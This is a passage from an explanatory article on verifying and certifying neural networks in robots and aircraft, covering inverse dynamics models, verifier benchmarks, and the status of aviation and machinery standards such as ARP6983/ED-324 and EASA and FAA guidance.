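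In robot learning, "inverse dynamics model" now often means a much larger network. A video model predicts what the camera will see as the robot does a task, and the inverse dynamics model then works out which actions lead from one frame to the next. An early example, from OpenAI's *Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), inferred key presses and mouse movements from recordings of Minecraft. It had about half a billion parameters, 150,000 times as many as the fuel gauge. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, applies the idea to robots and predicted video. Its inverse dynamics model includes an image encoder called SigLIP 2, whose smallest version alone has 86 million parameters.

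Such a model is not far from VGG16 in parameter count, and a verifier might well prove that small changes to one pair of frames hardly alter the action. But this would show only that the action is stable. To prove that it is correct, the engineer needs a forward model that gives the frames a known action would produce, for every scene the robot may encounter. No equation does that, and if a learned video model were used instead, the proof would apply to the frames it predicts rather than to the robot's actual behavior.

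The earlier benchmark with generated pictures of vehicles is a small version of such a proof. In 2026 the best tools decided 20 of the 21 cases: eight properties held and 12 had counterexamples. The verifiers can therefore handle networks with up to 68 million parameters when only five numbers vary, but in most of these cases the network was not accurate enough to pass.

### What aviation authorities accept

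The usual standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires developers to trace every line of code to a requirement. Developers cannot do this for a neural network, because no single weight implements a requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examines the existing standards and lists the concerns that a new standard must address before authorities can use it to certify AI.

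SAE, an engineering standards body, is writing that standard with its European counterpart EUROCAE through a joint committee that dates from 2019. The document, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, covers aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December and a committee meeting on 7 December.

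The committee's secretary is Radoslaw Zakrzewski of Simmonds Precision Products, whose proofs for neural fuel gauges date from 2001. Developers of such gauges still have no finished standard to follow.

Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the feedforward networks in these proofs always return the same output for the same input on a given machine. EUROCAE's page for the committee describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which does not fit these networks. They are hard to certify because nobody wrote down what they should do between the training points.

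Regulators have published guidance, but it leaves much open. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper from the European regulator EASA, covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. A fuel gauge that informs a pilot fits this scope better than a network that moves a control surface many times a second. The paper treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a trained model is robust. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

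In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. A verifier's proof applies to one set of weights, so it suits learned AI. The roadmap favours introducing AI incrementally, starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience. It is a plan for developing approval methods and does not specify which proof from an applicant would be enough.

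### What a proof counts for

For conventional aircraft software, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs if they justify the soundness of the method. If a tool replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output, the developers must also qualify the tool, which means providing evidence that it works. Neural network verifiers would be difficult to qualify because they are large research programs that change every year. If a verifier produces proofs that a small separate program can check, the developers could qualify that program instead.

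Collins Aerospace's work on predicting how long an aircraft component will last is the closest thing to a trial run for networks. The networks it uses are closely related to the fuel gauge. EASA and Collins published a joint study in 2023, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. The Collins benchmark's designers cite the study to support the view that checking a trained model's correctness and robustness is crucial for showing that it has no unintended functions.

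In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 cases in this benchmark, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to 17. The proofs don't show that the estimate is correct, because the properties include no forward model of how the component wears. A proved bound on recovery error, like the one for the fuel gauge, would be stronger evidence of accuracy, but the developer would also have to justify the forward model.

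Neither kind of proof replaces evidence about the training data, the sensors or the computer that runs the network. A statistical bound, which Zakrzewski thought authorities could accept, also needs evidence that the test conditions match those in service.

There appears to be no public record of a regulator approving a neural inverse model for a safety-critical function. The first applicant would have to agree with the regulator, case by case, on what evidence is needed.

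### Robots and machinery

Many robots already run learned models without a proof about the network. One reason is that ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, focuses its requirements on safety functions such as protective stops and speed limits. If separate hardware and software provide these functions reliably, the network that calculates the torques can be wrong without making the robot unsafe. The manufacturer then has to show that these functions work, as with run-time assurance.

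The position changes if the network itself performs a safety function, for example by estimating how far a person is from the robot. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A network that keeps learning in service clearly fits that description. It is less clear whether a network with fixed weights does, so a manufacturer should settle the question before choosing how to certify the machine.

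### Is verification too far behind?

Small verified networks are arguably enough for many functions. A fuel gauge has four unknowns and a collision-avoidance network has five inputs, and neither task needs millions of parameters. An engineer can also shrink the part that needs a proof, as with the six friction networks, or keep a small verified network as a fallback for a large one. The best verifiers now solve nearly all the competition problems of this size, but there is no accepted standard for judging how much a proof is worth.

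Manganaris and colleagues are less optimistic about learned robot controllers in general, writing that confidence in them appears "fundamentally constrained by the very increase in policy complexity" that made them useful. They have in mind robots that pursue open-ended goals beside people in homes, hospitals and traffic. A robot that folds laundry from camera images could not do the job with a five-input network. Faster verifiers would help only partly, because nobody has a forward model of every room the robot may enter.

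Even on small problems, a proof may not give the developer a usable safety case. The fuel gauge's proved error bound of about 15% is poor for an instrument that pilots rely on, and the verified racing cars still hit walls. In both cases the verifier worked as intended, but developers still needed to train a better network or build a better model of the sensor.

The two views therefore mostly apply to different machines. If the forward model is trustworthy and has only a few variables, an engineer can reasonably plan a safety case around a proof, although the first applicants will have to persuade a regulator before a standard is finished. If the network turns video into actions, the developer cannot base the safety case on a proof about the network in 2026 and has to rely on something else, such as a separate system that limits the robot's speed and force regardless of the network's output.
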